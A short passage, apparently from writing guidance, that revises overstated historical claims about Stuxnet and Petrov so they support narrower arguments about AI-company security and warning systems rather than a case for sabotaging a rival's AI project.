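| "Stuxnet destroyed a fifth of Iran's centrifuges and set its bomb back two years, so sabotage can stop a rival's AI project." | "Stuxnet damaged centrifuges in a closely guarded Iranian plant, probably hundreds of them, so a state can sabotage a rival's most protected technology, though the plant's output rose while the machines were breaking." |

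The new sentence leaves out the pipeline explosion because readers would remember it even if the writer added that nobody has confirmed it.

The sentence about Petrov is no less alarming without "saved the world." The revised sentence also supports the rule that no single warning system should be able to start a war, which is narrower and more useful than the original.

The sentence about Stuxnet includes both the damage and the fact that weakens the argument for sabotage, so anyone who quotes it will find that fact harder to leave out. The sentence supports a warning to AI companies about their security, but not a plan to hold back a rival by sabotage.
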